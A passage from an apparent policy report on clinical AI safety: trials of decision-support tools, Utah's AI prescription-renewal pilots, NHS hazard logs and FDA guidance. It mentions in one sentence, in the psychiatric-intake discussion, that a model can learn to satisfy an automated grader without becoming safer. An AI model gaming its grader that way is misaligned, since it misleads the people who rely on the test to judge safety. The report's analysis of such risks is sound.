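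The strongest test of benefit is a later randomised trial. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. Clinicians with AI wrote better notes, as in the earlier study, but their patients' health was not clearly better.

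Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and 4% as unsafe to some degree. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts judged the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. Since nearly all the advice was good, most of these clinicians must have failed to act on good advice. Clinicians can therefore trust an AI too little as well as too much, and a general warning to be more sceptical would make the first problem worse.

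Acceptance also varies between places, so a service can't assume that its own clinicians will behave like Penda's. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics changed their prescribing for more than half of patients after seeing an LLM's feedback.

### The argument against relying on a clinician in the loop

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, 2026) describes a doctor examining a patient's thyroid with ultrasound. The doctor sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the AI's answer could lead to needless treatment, but rejecting it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and risking blame if the AI turns out to be right. So even a doctor who wants to use independent judgement has reasons to go along with the AI.

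The article argues that requiring approval moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who already work at the limits of their time and attention. It calls "fragile" the assumption that doctors can care for patients and also reliably detect errors in complex software. A Lancet viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion. According to HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), the viewpoint claims that review often becomes quick, superficial approval because of time pressure, automation bias and the way institutions work.

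The experiments support the view that a clinician's approval can't serve as the final safeguard, but they don't show that review is useless. The pathologists in the lung study avoided most of the AI's errors, and even in the Pakistan study many physicians weren't misled by the planted errors.

One response is to design the review better. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who agree that involving a clinician isn't enough by itself. They say the clinician must also know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it and be able to intervene in practice.

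A service can check whether its reviewers have enough time, know the system and are able to intervene. A doctor who has to approve 60 AI-written plans an hour has a minute for each and can't assess them properly. Reviewers also need to know the system's particular weaknesses, such as giving less urgent advice to young women with headaches, and they need to be able to phone the patient. A service could also measure its reviewers by occasionally mixing in test cases with known errors, much as airports add images of weapons to luggage scans. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 such errors, managers could expect about 40% of similar mistakes to get through.

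The main objection to this reply is that a doctor who questions the patient again and thinks through the case independently may need nearly as much time as a normal consultation takes. Companies that promise to save clinicians' time therefore have a reason to keep reviews short, and eventually to stop reviewing most cases.

### Loss of skill

Review could also weaken over time if doctors who rely on AI lose practice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced software to highlight growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the software was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in workload or in the patients could explain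 part of the fall.

The opposite may have happened in Kenya. During the study by Korom and colleagues, the share of visits whose first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests that they learned to avoid some errors before the tool flagged them. They may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert. Penda's clinicians had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's output, whereas the Polish software highlighted growths during the examination. That difference might affect clinicians' skills, but two studies of such different work can't show whether it does.

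### Utah's plan to reduce review

Utah's Doctronic pilot, which began in January 2026, is testing what happens when doctors stop checking every decision. A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of a current medicine. The program checks a prescription database for a newer dose, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

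The program can't start a new medicine, change a treatment or handle controlled substances such as opioids. The company also excluded all injectable drugs. The program still covers 191 medicines, according to Fierce Healthcare, and the original list included blood thinners and drugs for abnormal heart rhythms.

Nolla's acne pilot, which started in October 2026, is narrower in its medicines but goes further in another way, because the AI chooses a new treatment. Both reduce review in stages:

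| Physician's role | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Reviews every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | At least 10% each month |

The Doctronic figures come from its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the Nolla figures from HealthDay. Fierce Healthcare describes Doctronic's second stage differently, reporting that the company would check only 10% of cases. A physician would then review about 100 of the next 1,000 patients' cases instead of all of them. The agreement's benchmarks for moving between stages include how often physicians agree with the AI, but don't include a minimum rate.

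### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They objected that the AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight, and that they had learned of the agreement only after the state made it. The board's head said members found out from news reports, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which also reports that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the program is a doctor.

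The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still approving every renewal. They also told the board that letters of this kind should originate in public meetings.

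The state's answer is reasonable for the first stage, but the board was worried about what would come after it. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board to press for physician oversight and strong safeguards. The state later formed a working group with the board and removed two drugs from Doctronic's list. Nolla met with the board before getting approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee Nolla's reviews.

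### Results so far

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as none, minor or minor-to-moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the state thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had left most measurements of benefit until later.

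In the first five months of data, the first physician agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. Of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 720, and the first physician would have held back about 65 of these to ask for more information. A second physician usually thought this unnecessary. But in the second stage, all 65 prescriptions would have gone to a pharmacy before anyone read them. In the third, a physician reviewing 5% to 10% of renewals would see about three to seven of those 65.

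The 91% may also overstate how good the AI is. Physicians reviewing a renewal know that the AI recommended it, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that some will approve it even when the AI is wrong. Utah could test this by having some physicians decide from the patient's answers alone, then comparing their decisions with the AI's.

### What no harm in a small sample proves

If none of the *n* patients in a pilot comes to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, by the same rule given earlier for missed emergencies. For example, a program that harms 3% of patients has about a 5% chance of harming none of its first 100, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The table applies this rule to the stages of the two pilots.

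| Patients with no harm | Stage completed | True rate could be as high as | Harmed per 100,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla, first | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | Doctronic, first | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 500 | Nolla, second | 0.6% | 600 |
| 1,250 | Doctronic, second | 0.24% | 240 |

The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. But even when they find no harm, studies this small can't show whether a program is harmless or would harm hundreds of people once widely used. The same limit applies to a study in Doctronic's application, which found no invented clinical facts in 500 urgent-care consultations, because the real rate could still be 0.6%.

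The calculation also assumes that someone would notice any harm. If follow-up detects only half of the injuries, the upper limits double, so 500 patients with no reported harm would be compatible with a rate as high as 1.2%. Utah's statement about serious incidents depended on reports from the company and the public. A patient whose kidneys slowly got worse on a renewed drug might never suspect the drug, and so might not report it.

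A more basic problem is that physicians approve every prescription in the first stage, so an absence of harm shows only that the AI and the physicians are safe together. To estimate how safe the AI would be alone, the state needs to know how many renewals would have caused harm if the physicians hadn't stopped them. Doctronic's risk ratings of disagreements help, but they leave out errors that the AI and the physicians both made.

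Totals can also hide the riskiest cases. Even if the first 250 patients each renewed one medicine and were spread evenly over 191 drugs, the pilot would have little more than one patient per drug. Common drugs such as statins will probably account for many requests, leaving some others untested.

Reviewing a sample of renewals afterward won't necessarily catch the dangerous ones. If the program issued 1,000 renewals a month and five of them were dangerous, a random 10% check would miss all five in 59% of months, and a 5% check would miss them all in 77%. The state could use the same physician time better by requiring review of every renewal for the riskiest drugs, such as blood thinners, and of a smaller share of the rest.

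## What a clinical safety case must contain

A pilot the size of Utah's can't show that a program is safe to work alone, and even a large study of one version wouldn't show how safe the next one is. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power combine several kinds of evidence in a *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case for a symptom chatbot has to cover how it could hurt people, what safeguards prevent that, and how anyone would find out if those safeguards failed.

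### The standards and their present status

Makers of medical devices manage risk under ISO 14971, an international standard. The NHS in England has two more standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the company that makes the software, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital, GP practice or other organisation that uses it. ISO 14971 covers risks to patients, users and the environment, while DCB0129 covers only risks to patients, according to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*. Under ISO 14971 the maker keeps a risk management file, mainly for regulators. DCB0129 requires a safety case report and a *hazard log*, the working record of what could go wrong, how serious it would be, and what controls are in place.

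The NHS standards date from 2009 and their current versions from 2018, before LLM chatbots existed. In 2025 NHS England ran 11 focus groups on the standards, described in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Every group wanted to keep the standards mandatory but found serious gaps, including in AI governance. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The 2018 versions still apply until NHS England revises them.

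Many NHS tools have no safety case. Oskrochi asked 239 NHS organisations in early 2025 which digital health technologies they used and whether these met the two standards. The replies covered 14,747 deployments, and about 70% had no documented assurance, according to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*. That figure includes every kind of digital tool, and missing paperwork doesn't prove that a tool is dangerous. But it means a hospital's use of a tool is weak evidence that anyone there has checked it.

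### From intended use to sign-off

Work on a clinical safety case starts with a precise statement of *intended use*. "Advises adults in England with a new symptom where to seek care and how soon" is specific enough for the safety team to know which dangers to look for, whereas "helps people understand their symptoms" would fit almost any product. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that participants at the February 2026 workshop worried that broad wording makes it hard to tell when a product has started doing something new.

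The team then lists the hazards and rates each for severity and likelihood. An example matrix in the NHS guidance combines the two ratings into a score from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 are usually acceptable, 3 is acceptable only if reducing the risk further is impractical, and 4 and 5 are unacceptable.

The safety case then sets out the controls. ISO 14971 ranks designing the danger out first, protective measures such as an automatic block second, and warnings last. A line telling users to see a doctor if they are worried is a warning, so it is the weakest kind of control. After testing the controls, the team rates the risk again, checks whether the controls have created new hazards, and weighs the total remaining risk against the benefit.

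A *clinical safety officer*, a registered clinician trained in risk management, reviews all this and decides whether to sign it off. According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, the organisation's safety group must also approve the hazard log and safety case for some products before release. For other products, the decision may be left to an officer who works for the company whose launch a refusal would delay. The focus groups thought the current checks on compliance were too weak.

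The organisation that uses the tool then does its own assessment under DCB0160. Concentric's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*, for a digital consent form that doesn't diagnose anything, lists the controls the hospital itself must put in place. A triage chatbot would need a similar list, because its maker can't ensure that someone at the GP practice reads urgent messages.

### A worked hazard log entry

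The 41-year-old woman whose tool never asked about the sudden start of her headache makes a good example. Suppose a service has 20,000 conversations a year about new headaches, and 1% of these people, or 200, have bleeding around the brain. Without controls, the tool fails to ask about a sudden start in a fifth of conversations, and 20 people with a bleed get routine advice as a result. A quarter of them die or become disabled because treatment comes too late. Risk managers often split the likelihood of harm in the same way:

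chance of harm = chance of the dangerous situation × chance that it leads to harm

Here that is 1 in 1,000 × 1 in 4, or 1 in 4,000 conversations, which means five people a year. Suppose the controls cut the share of conversations in which the question isn't asked from 20% to 1%. One person with a bleed would then get routine advice each year for this reason, and one would be seriously harmed every four years.

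| Field | Entry (all figures invented) |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A patient with a brain bleed gets routine advice because the tool never asked whether the pain peaked within seconds |
| Possible harm | Death or permanent disability from late treatment |
| Severity | Major |
| Before controls | Five people harmed a year; likelihood medium; score 3 |
| After controls | One person harmed every four years; likelihood low; score 3 |
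| Decision | Clinical safety officer accepts the remaining risk for three months, then reviews it against hospital records |

The log also needs a control, a test and a monitoring measure for each cause:

| Cause | Control | Test before release | Measure after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model treats an unreported symptom as absent | Software blocks routine advice until the patient has answered the question | Simulated patients who reveal the sudden start only if asked | Daily share of headache conversations that end without the question |
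| Patient misunderstands the question | Ask again in plainer words; treat an unclear answer as "not ruled out" | Try the wording on people who have had a bleed, and on people with limited English | Share of unclear answers, by age and language |
| Patient calls it neck pain or "my usual migraine" | The same question applies to these complaints | Cases that never use the word "headache" | Confirmed bleeds in patients to whom the rule was never applied |
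| Patient leaves early | Ask the question first; send a follow-up message | Count how many volunteers leave before it | Share who leave early, and share of those who reply to the message |
| An update breaks the block | No release until every test passes; keep the old version ready | Rerun all the tests above | Conversations without the question on the first day after an update |

The score stays at 3 even though the controls make harm 20 times rarer, because the matrix is too coarse to show the change. The severity rating is also debatable. In the NHS example, one death is "major" and several deaths are "catastrophic". A tool that repeats a mistake can kill several people one at a time. If the team rated that as catastrophic, the score would be 4 and the tool couldn't be released.

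The entry leaves out people who wrongly answer no. If 95% of people with a bleed say yes, about 10 a year will say no, which is ten times the number still at risk because they aren't asked. They need a separate entry, and someone has to add the entries together, or the officer could approve each risk without seeing the total. If 10% of people without a bleed say yes, the block could also send up to 380 more of them to hospital each year, because nearly everyone would be asked.

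### Why LLMs strain these methods

The team could write that entry because it already knew which question mattered. Hazard analysis works best when engineers can list all of a program's possible inputs and outputs. In 2022 Festor and colleagues did this for the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis. It can choose only among 25 combinations of fluid and drug doses, so doctors could define the dangerous choices in advance. Nobody can list every input and output for a chatbot, because it can accept and produce any text.

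An AI product can also go beyond its intended use without anyone changing it. TORTUS is an LLM product that writes up consultations for clinicians and isn't meant to influence diagnosis. In real use, about 39% of its notes showed signs of content outside that purpose, and 20% still did with its safety filters on, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), which covers a test programme the regulator runs with developers.

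Passing a test once is less reassuring for an LLM, because it can give a different answer to the same words. If a model gives dangerous advice in 5% of its replies to a case, a single run will miss the fault 95% of the time. Testers would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Many companies also build on another company's model, which may be changed without their noticing.

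*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes adding explanations of a model's predictions to the hazard log and safety case. This suits a sepsis score, because a safety officer can check which measurements triggered the alert. For LLMs, the proposal relies on documents about the model's design and training data. Testers have to observe the model's behaviour, because these documents can't show whether it will ask a patient about the start of a headache.

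Lim, He and colleagues (2025) present the most fully developed method for that in *MATRIX*. They replaced the endless list of possible messages with a finite list of types. In workshops with AI developers, a clinician and a safety specialist, they identified 17 kinds of patient input, such as mentions of an emergency, and 28 behaviours a safe system should show. They then applied SHARD, a method that uses set keywords to work out how each behaviour could fail, and found 40 hazardous scenarios.

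One LLM then played the patients in these scenarios, and another judged the conversations. To check the judge, ten clinicians and several models looked for hazards in 240 written dialogues. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 99.9% of the hazardous dialogues and the clinicians detected 95%, while both correctly identified 84% of the safe ones as safe. Lim and colleagues then ran 2,100 conversations with five models, all now old. The models correctly handled emergencies within the tool's scope only 18% of the time, and those outside it 33%.

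The judge's errors explain little of this. If it wrongly failed 16% of safe conversations here too, the 18% would rise only to about 21%. The same correction would raise the best model's overall score from 69% to about 82%. That model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also the judge, so it graded its own conversations. The hazards in the 240 dialogues may also have been easy to spot, because an LLM had inserted them on purpose. Several of the researchers work for Ufonia, which develops clinical conversation software. The method could be used to test advice on undiagnosed symptoms, but the results don't apply there because the scenarios come from routine care such as cataract follow-up.

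A finite list is also limited by what its writers know. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) used larger groups for this step. Expert panels agreed on 21 safety risks, and the researchers used these to create 256 simulated patients designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. But the project also trained its model on simulated patients with an automated grader. A safety case would need patients and graders that had no part in the training, since a model can learn to satisfy a grader without becoming safer.

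### The ladder of evidence

Every stage of testing exposes patients to more risk than the one before, so a tool should have to pass each stage before moving to the next.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on past cases | Whether the model recognises an illness from facts someone else collected | Whether it would have asked for them |
| Simulated patients who withhold information | Whether it asks, including in rare emergencies | Whether real patients behave the same way |
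| Silent running beside normal care | How it does with a service's own patients | What people do with its advice |
| Supervised use | Whether the conversation and handover work in practice | How safe it is without the supervisor |
| Randomised trial with patient outcomes | Whether patients do better overall | Very rare harms, or the safety of later versions |

Most research is still at the first stage. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 519 LLM evaluations published up to early 2024, of which only 5% used real patient data. A later review of 4,609 studies found 19 prospective randomised trials with real patients.

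Tests that let a model gather its own evidence should grade the questions it asks as well as its diagnosis. In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a Gemini model diagnosed 49.4% of cases correctly but collected adequate evidence in only 42.5%, so in at least 6.9% of cases it was right without adequate evidence. A test of accuracy alone counts those cases as successes, but guessing in the same way could be fatal for another patient.

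Simulated patients need testing too. Sivanathan and colleagues want developers to show first that clinicians can't tell simulated conversations from real ones, then that rare emergencies are as common and varied in the simulation as in real life, and finally that results with the simulator predict results with real patients. The first is the easiest to show and the weakest evidence of safety. Lim and colleagues ran a workshop with 13 members of the public, and in three of four comparisons most participants judged the AI conversation more realistic than the real one. The Oxford trial had already shown that believable simulated users can be poor predictors of real ones.

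Silent running means that the tool assesses real patients but nobody acts on its output. It is worth doing because laboratory results may not hold in real use, as two of TORTUS's filters show. The first blocks attempts to make the model do things outside its purpose. It worked well against artificial attacks in the laboratory but made no significant difference in real use, because clinicians weren't attacking the system. The second, which removes invented content, cut out-of-scope passages from 2.2% to 0.3% in the laboratory but only from 2.9% to 1.3% in real notes, according to the company's account in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026).

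However, a chatbot that interviews patients can't be fully tested in silence. If it only reads a nurse's conversation, its own questions go untested. The service learns more if the chatbot interviews the patient and hides its advice, but its questions may still alarm or reassure the patient. Someone independent must also read its urgent warnings each day, because it would be wrong to record a possible brain bleed for research without acting on it.

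When an AI system is tested under supervision, the number of times supervisors intervene is more informative than the absence of harm. In the AMIE clinic study by Brodeur and colleagues, the supervisors' three comments revealed more about the system's weaknesses than the lack of injuries did. A randomised trial can then show whether patients benefit, but even a large one can leave that uncertain, as the trial at Penda's clinics did. The company may also have replaced the model by the time the results are published.

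### Checking the tool locally

A tool that passed every stage elsewhere can still fail in a new place, as the kidney disease models did when moved from India to Boston. Few organisations can measure rare misses themselves, since a single GP practice might see one brain bleed in a year. Organisations can pool their results, and each can check what differs locally: which languages patients speak, how long ambulances take, and whether the same-day clinic the tool recommends is open on Sunday.

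Some gaps in the evidence affect a whole country's data. Participants in the MHRA workshop discussed DeepX AI, whose tool assesses skin lesions, and noted that British datasets contain few images of darker skin. A good average result could therefore hide poor results for patients with darker skin. Until the company has enough data, it can either limit who may use the tool or rely on foreign or artificial images, which regulators may not accept.

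### When the model changes

Companies often update LLM products. To avoid a full reassessment each time, a company can write a *predetermined change control plan*, which sets out in advance which changes it may make, how it will test them and what result counts as a pass. Workshop participants thought such a plan could cover small changes to a model's instructions, but usually not a switch to a new version of the underlying model, which would need a fresh assessment.

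Small drops in sensitivity can add up over several updates. If a company allows any update that lowers sensitivity by no more than one percentage point, five updates could take the tool from 95% to 90%, doubling the number of missed emergencies even though every update passed. To prevent this, the company should compare each new version with the one the safety officer originally approved, as well as with the previous one. It will also need to add new test cases as its patients change, while keeping enough old ones for a fair comparison.

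### Finding the cases that went wrong

Because hospitals often don't know that a patient consulted a chatbot, the service has to look for its own missed emergencies. Working backwards from diagnoses is easier than following all 20,000 people with headaches. The service can check which patients diagnosed with a brain bleed at local hospitals had used the tool in the previous nine days, and have a clinician read those conversations. Lin and colleagues used a similar window to find potential errors in emergency departments. The service must also search death records, since some patients never reach hospital. None of this is possible for a general-purpose chatbot that doesn't identify its users.

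Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. A useful report includes the full conversation, the version of the model and what happened to the patient. Without the conversation, which was missing in the bromide case, nobody can tell whether the fault lay in the question, the answer or the way the patient understood it. The organisation should send the report to the maker, which can check whether other customers have the same problem and add the problem to the hazard log. Reports may fall because staff have stopped filing them, so a fall isn't proof of safety.

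If clinicians review the tool's output, the service has to monitor the clinicians too. The MHRA found that people may check a product less carefully once it has proved reliable, and its workshops suggested watching for shorter review times and fewer edits. But a doctor may also get faster with practice, so planting known errors is a more direct test of how carefully they check.

### When to switch it off

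The safety case should state in advance what would make the service stop using the tool, because managers who depend on it will be tempted to wait for more evidence. Missed emergencies reveal a fault slowly. If an update broke the block in the headache example, the missing question would lead to routine advice for someone with a bleed about once every 18 days, up from once a year, and the hospital record of each case would arrive some time after that.

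Counting unasked questions is much faster. With about 55 headache conversations a day, the tool would normally fail to ask whether the headache started suddenly roughly once every two days. With the block broken, it would fail about 11 times a day. If the rule were to suspend advice after four failures in one day, the service would almost certainly catch the fault on the first day, and would suspend advice by mistake about once a year. Other criteria should apply after a single event. One confirmed death after a control failed should be enough to suspend advice on that complaint until someone has found the cause.

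A named person must have the authority to stop the tool at any hour, and patients need another source of advice when it stops. Workshop participants warned that returning to a service without AI can be unrealistic once staffing and working habits have changed around it. A hospital that has closed its nurse phone line can't reopen it at short notice, so it should keep an older version of the tool or a fixed questionnaire ready and practise switching to it. Turning off the tool doesn't help people it has already advised, so someone has to find every headache conversation since the faulty update in which the question is missing and phone those patients the same day.

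## What regulators require and propose

The NHS safety standards cover software used in the NHS in England. For a tool that people download themselves, a company usually has to prove safety before release only if the law counts the tool as a *medical device*.

### How the same chatbot can fall inside or outside the rules

In the United States, Britain and the European Union, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. Regulators judge that intent mainly from the maker's labels, instructions and advertising. Suppose two companies build on the same LLM. One sells an app that tells people whether a headache is an emergency. The other offers an assistant for any topic and states in its terms that it isn't for diagnosis. Someone with a sudden headache could type the same words into both and get the same reply, but only the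 first company would clearly have to follow the rules for medical devices.

Regulators have good reason to consider a product's intended purpose, because otherwise a search engine or a medical textbook could count as a medical device when people use it to work out what is wrong with them. The stated purpose also helps regulators decide what to test. But a company can disclaim a use and still profit from it, and the disclaimer is harder to believe once the company has built health features. OpenAI executives, for example, say that ChatGPT isn't meant for diagnosis, yet its users can connect their medical records to it.

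A product can also go beyond the purpose that decided whether it counts as a medical device. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes recent MHRA guidance on software that listens to consultations. Such software is not a medical device if it is meant only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to check. But the notes written by TORTUS went beyond that purpose.

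### The American exemption for clinicians' software

In 2016 the US Congress took some software out of the legal definition of a device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, has no say over *clinical decision support* software that passes all four of these tests:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
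2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's notes or a guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

An LLM that reads a doctor's typed notes and lists possible diagnoses might not need FDA review, while one that also interprets the patient's ECG would be a medical device.

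The FDA changed its reading of these tests in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave a single answer instead of a list of options. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA was adding conditions with no clear basis in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Under the new guidance, the FDA won't enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software passes the other tests. The FDA published the new guidance on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January with the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

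This protects companies less than it may seem to. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* points out that the FDA did not say such software passes the third test. The agency is choosing not to enforce the rules, and could later decide to. Under both the old and new versions of the guidance, software fails this test if it gives a specific diagnostic "output or directive", according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*.

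Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA also does not define "clinically appropriate". This matters more for diagnosis than for choosing a drug once the diagnosis is known. If a model is wrongly confident that a patient has migraine, it will present migraine as the only reasonable diagnosis, and the doctor will see no mention of a brain bleed. The FDA's leniency makes most sense where a guideline or a test result leaves only one option.

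The guidance also changes how the FDA deals with urgent decisions. The 2022 version discussed automation bias and lack of time under the third test. The FDA has moved that discussion to the fourth, which concerns whether a clinician can really review the reasoning. National Law Review found one passage, possibly left in by oversight, that still says software for time-critical decisions fails the third test.

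The fourth test is based on the assumption that clinicians who can review the basis for advice will notice when it is wrong. The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues suggests that being able to review the basis gives much less protection than lawmakers seem to have expected.

### Tools for patients

Software that advises patients can't pass the third test, which covers only advice to health professionals. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* adds that the January guidance doesn't change the FDA's other policies on tools for patients and caregivers.

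The FDA doesn't review every symptom checker. Its long-standing policy on medical apps lists functions that may be devices but that it doesn't intend to regulate because it considers them low-risk. These include tools that use a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a clinician. The FDA wrote the policy with questionnaires in mind, and it is unclear how far it covers a chatbot that can discuss any illness and tell someone to stay at home. The law as written therefore gives patients more protection than it gives doctors, but the FDA may not enforce it for the tools that patients use most.

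### What the FDA is considering

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It covers products built on generative AI, which produces text or images and includes LLMs.

The paper would rate each function of a product on two scales. The first is how much the software does, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists its four levels:

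- information that doesn't direct an action, such as a score for the risk of heart disease
- information that does, such as a strong recommendation to seek emergency care
- action under a clinician's supervision
- action without supervision

The second scale is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high risk, even though the software only supplies information. For software acting on its own, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is lower risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

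Several details in the paper match problems found in tests of chatbots. Firm advice would count as no less directive if a chatbot added "talk to your doctor". Reviewers would look at whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions. They would mark a system down for sending everyone to hospital as well as for missing emergencies. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that tools for patients might also need tighter controls, because patients are less able to recognise an error.

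Sorting products by risk could lead companies to prefer vague advice. A clear instruction would probably help users more, as the Oxford trial suggested, but it would put a product in a higher risk category than a long list of possibilities would. The FDA says it would judge the substance of the advice, not its wording, which would reduce the incentive to be vague if reviewers applied this strictly.

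### Testing a product like a trainee doctor

To decide whether a product is ready for sale, the FDA is considering a *competency-based* evaluation, loosely modelled on how medicine trains and examines doctors. Examiners don't test a doctor on every case they might meet. A company would first run large numbers of test cases without patients, covering up to ten areas of competence depending on the product. For a triage chatbot, the useful ones include:

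| Area | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | How soon the system escalates as a case develops; whether it reassures people too readily |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions; settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Knowing its limits | False confidence; handing over to a clinician |
| Reliability | Whether the advice changes when someone rewords or repeats the question |
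| Fairness | Results by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |

The company would then confirm the results in more realistic settings. The paper lists five methods: testing on past patient records, running the product silently alongside normal care, using actors as patients, having clinicians judge real cases, and conducting a prospective study. Lower-risk products might not need the prospective study.

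The FDA's proposed framework would require testers to examine the finished product and not just the model inside it, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The critics of the ChatGPT Health study couldn't test the finished product, so the cause of its errors remained unclear. Whoever grades the answers, including an LLM, would also have to be independent of the product's maker and the model's developer. In several of the studies described earlier, one of the models under test also graded the answers.

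When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the product with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". With either comparison, a product that fails on must-not-miss diagnoses shouldn't pass just because its average performance is good enough.

### Proof before release or monitoring after it

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a product before release if the company monitors it closely afterwards. To monitor a product, companies could repeat the original tests, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for changes in performance. Innolitics, whose author had urged the FDA to do this since 2024, argues that a study before release covers one version of the model and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything.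 Monitoring can also catch failures nobody predicted.

This argument is strong on updates and on how real patients behave, but weak on rare emergencies. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's users have an emergency and it misses a tenth of them. Only 1 conversation in 1,000 would contain a missed emergency, and clinicians who read 500 random conversations would have a 61% chance of finding none. With a million users a month, the chatbot would miss about 1,000 emergencies a month. A test before release can consist entirely of emergencies, so 500 cases would reveal about 50 misses. The FDA could accept less evidence before release on how people use a product, but accepting less on whether the product recognises a stroke would be dangerous.

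The FDA also asks how product makers should detect and respond to changes in a model that another company supplies. It suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about training data, known failures and planned updates, and that product makers could cite these filings in their own applications. The product maker would still have to show that the finished product works.

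### The status of the paper

None of this is binding. The FDA describes its paper as neither draft nor final guidance, and says the paper does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. According to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*, the monitoring ideas might need new powers, while the ideas for testing before release seem to fit existing processes. The FDA's paper contains 26 questions, and the comment period closed on 19 October 2026.

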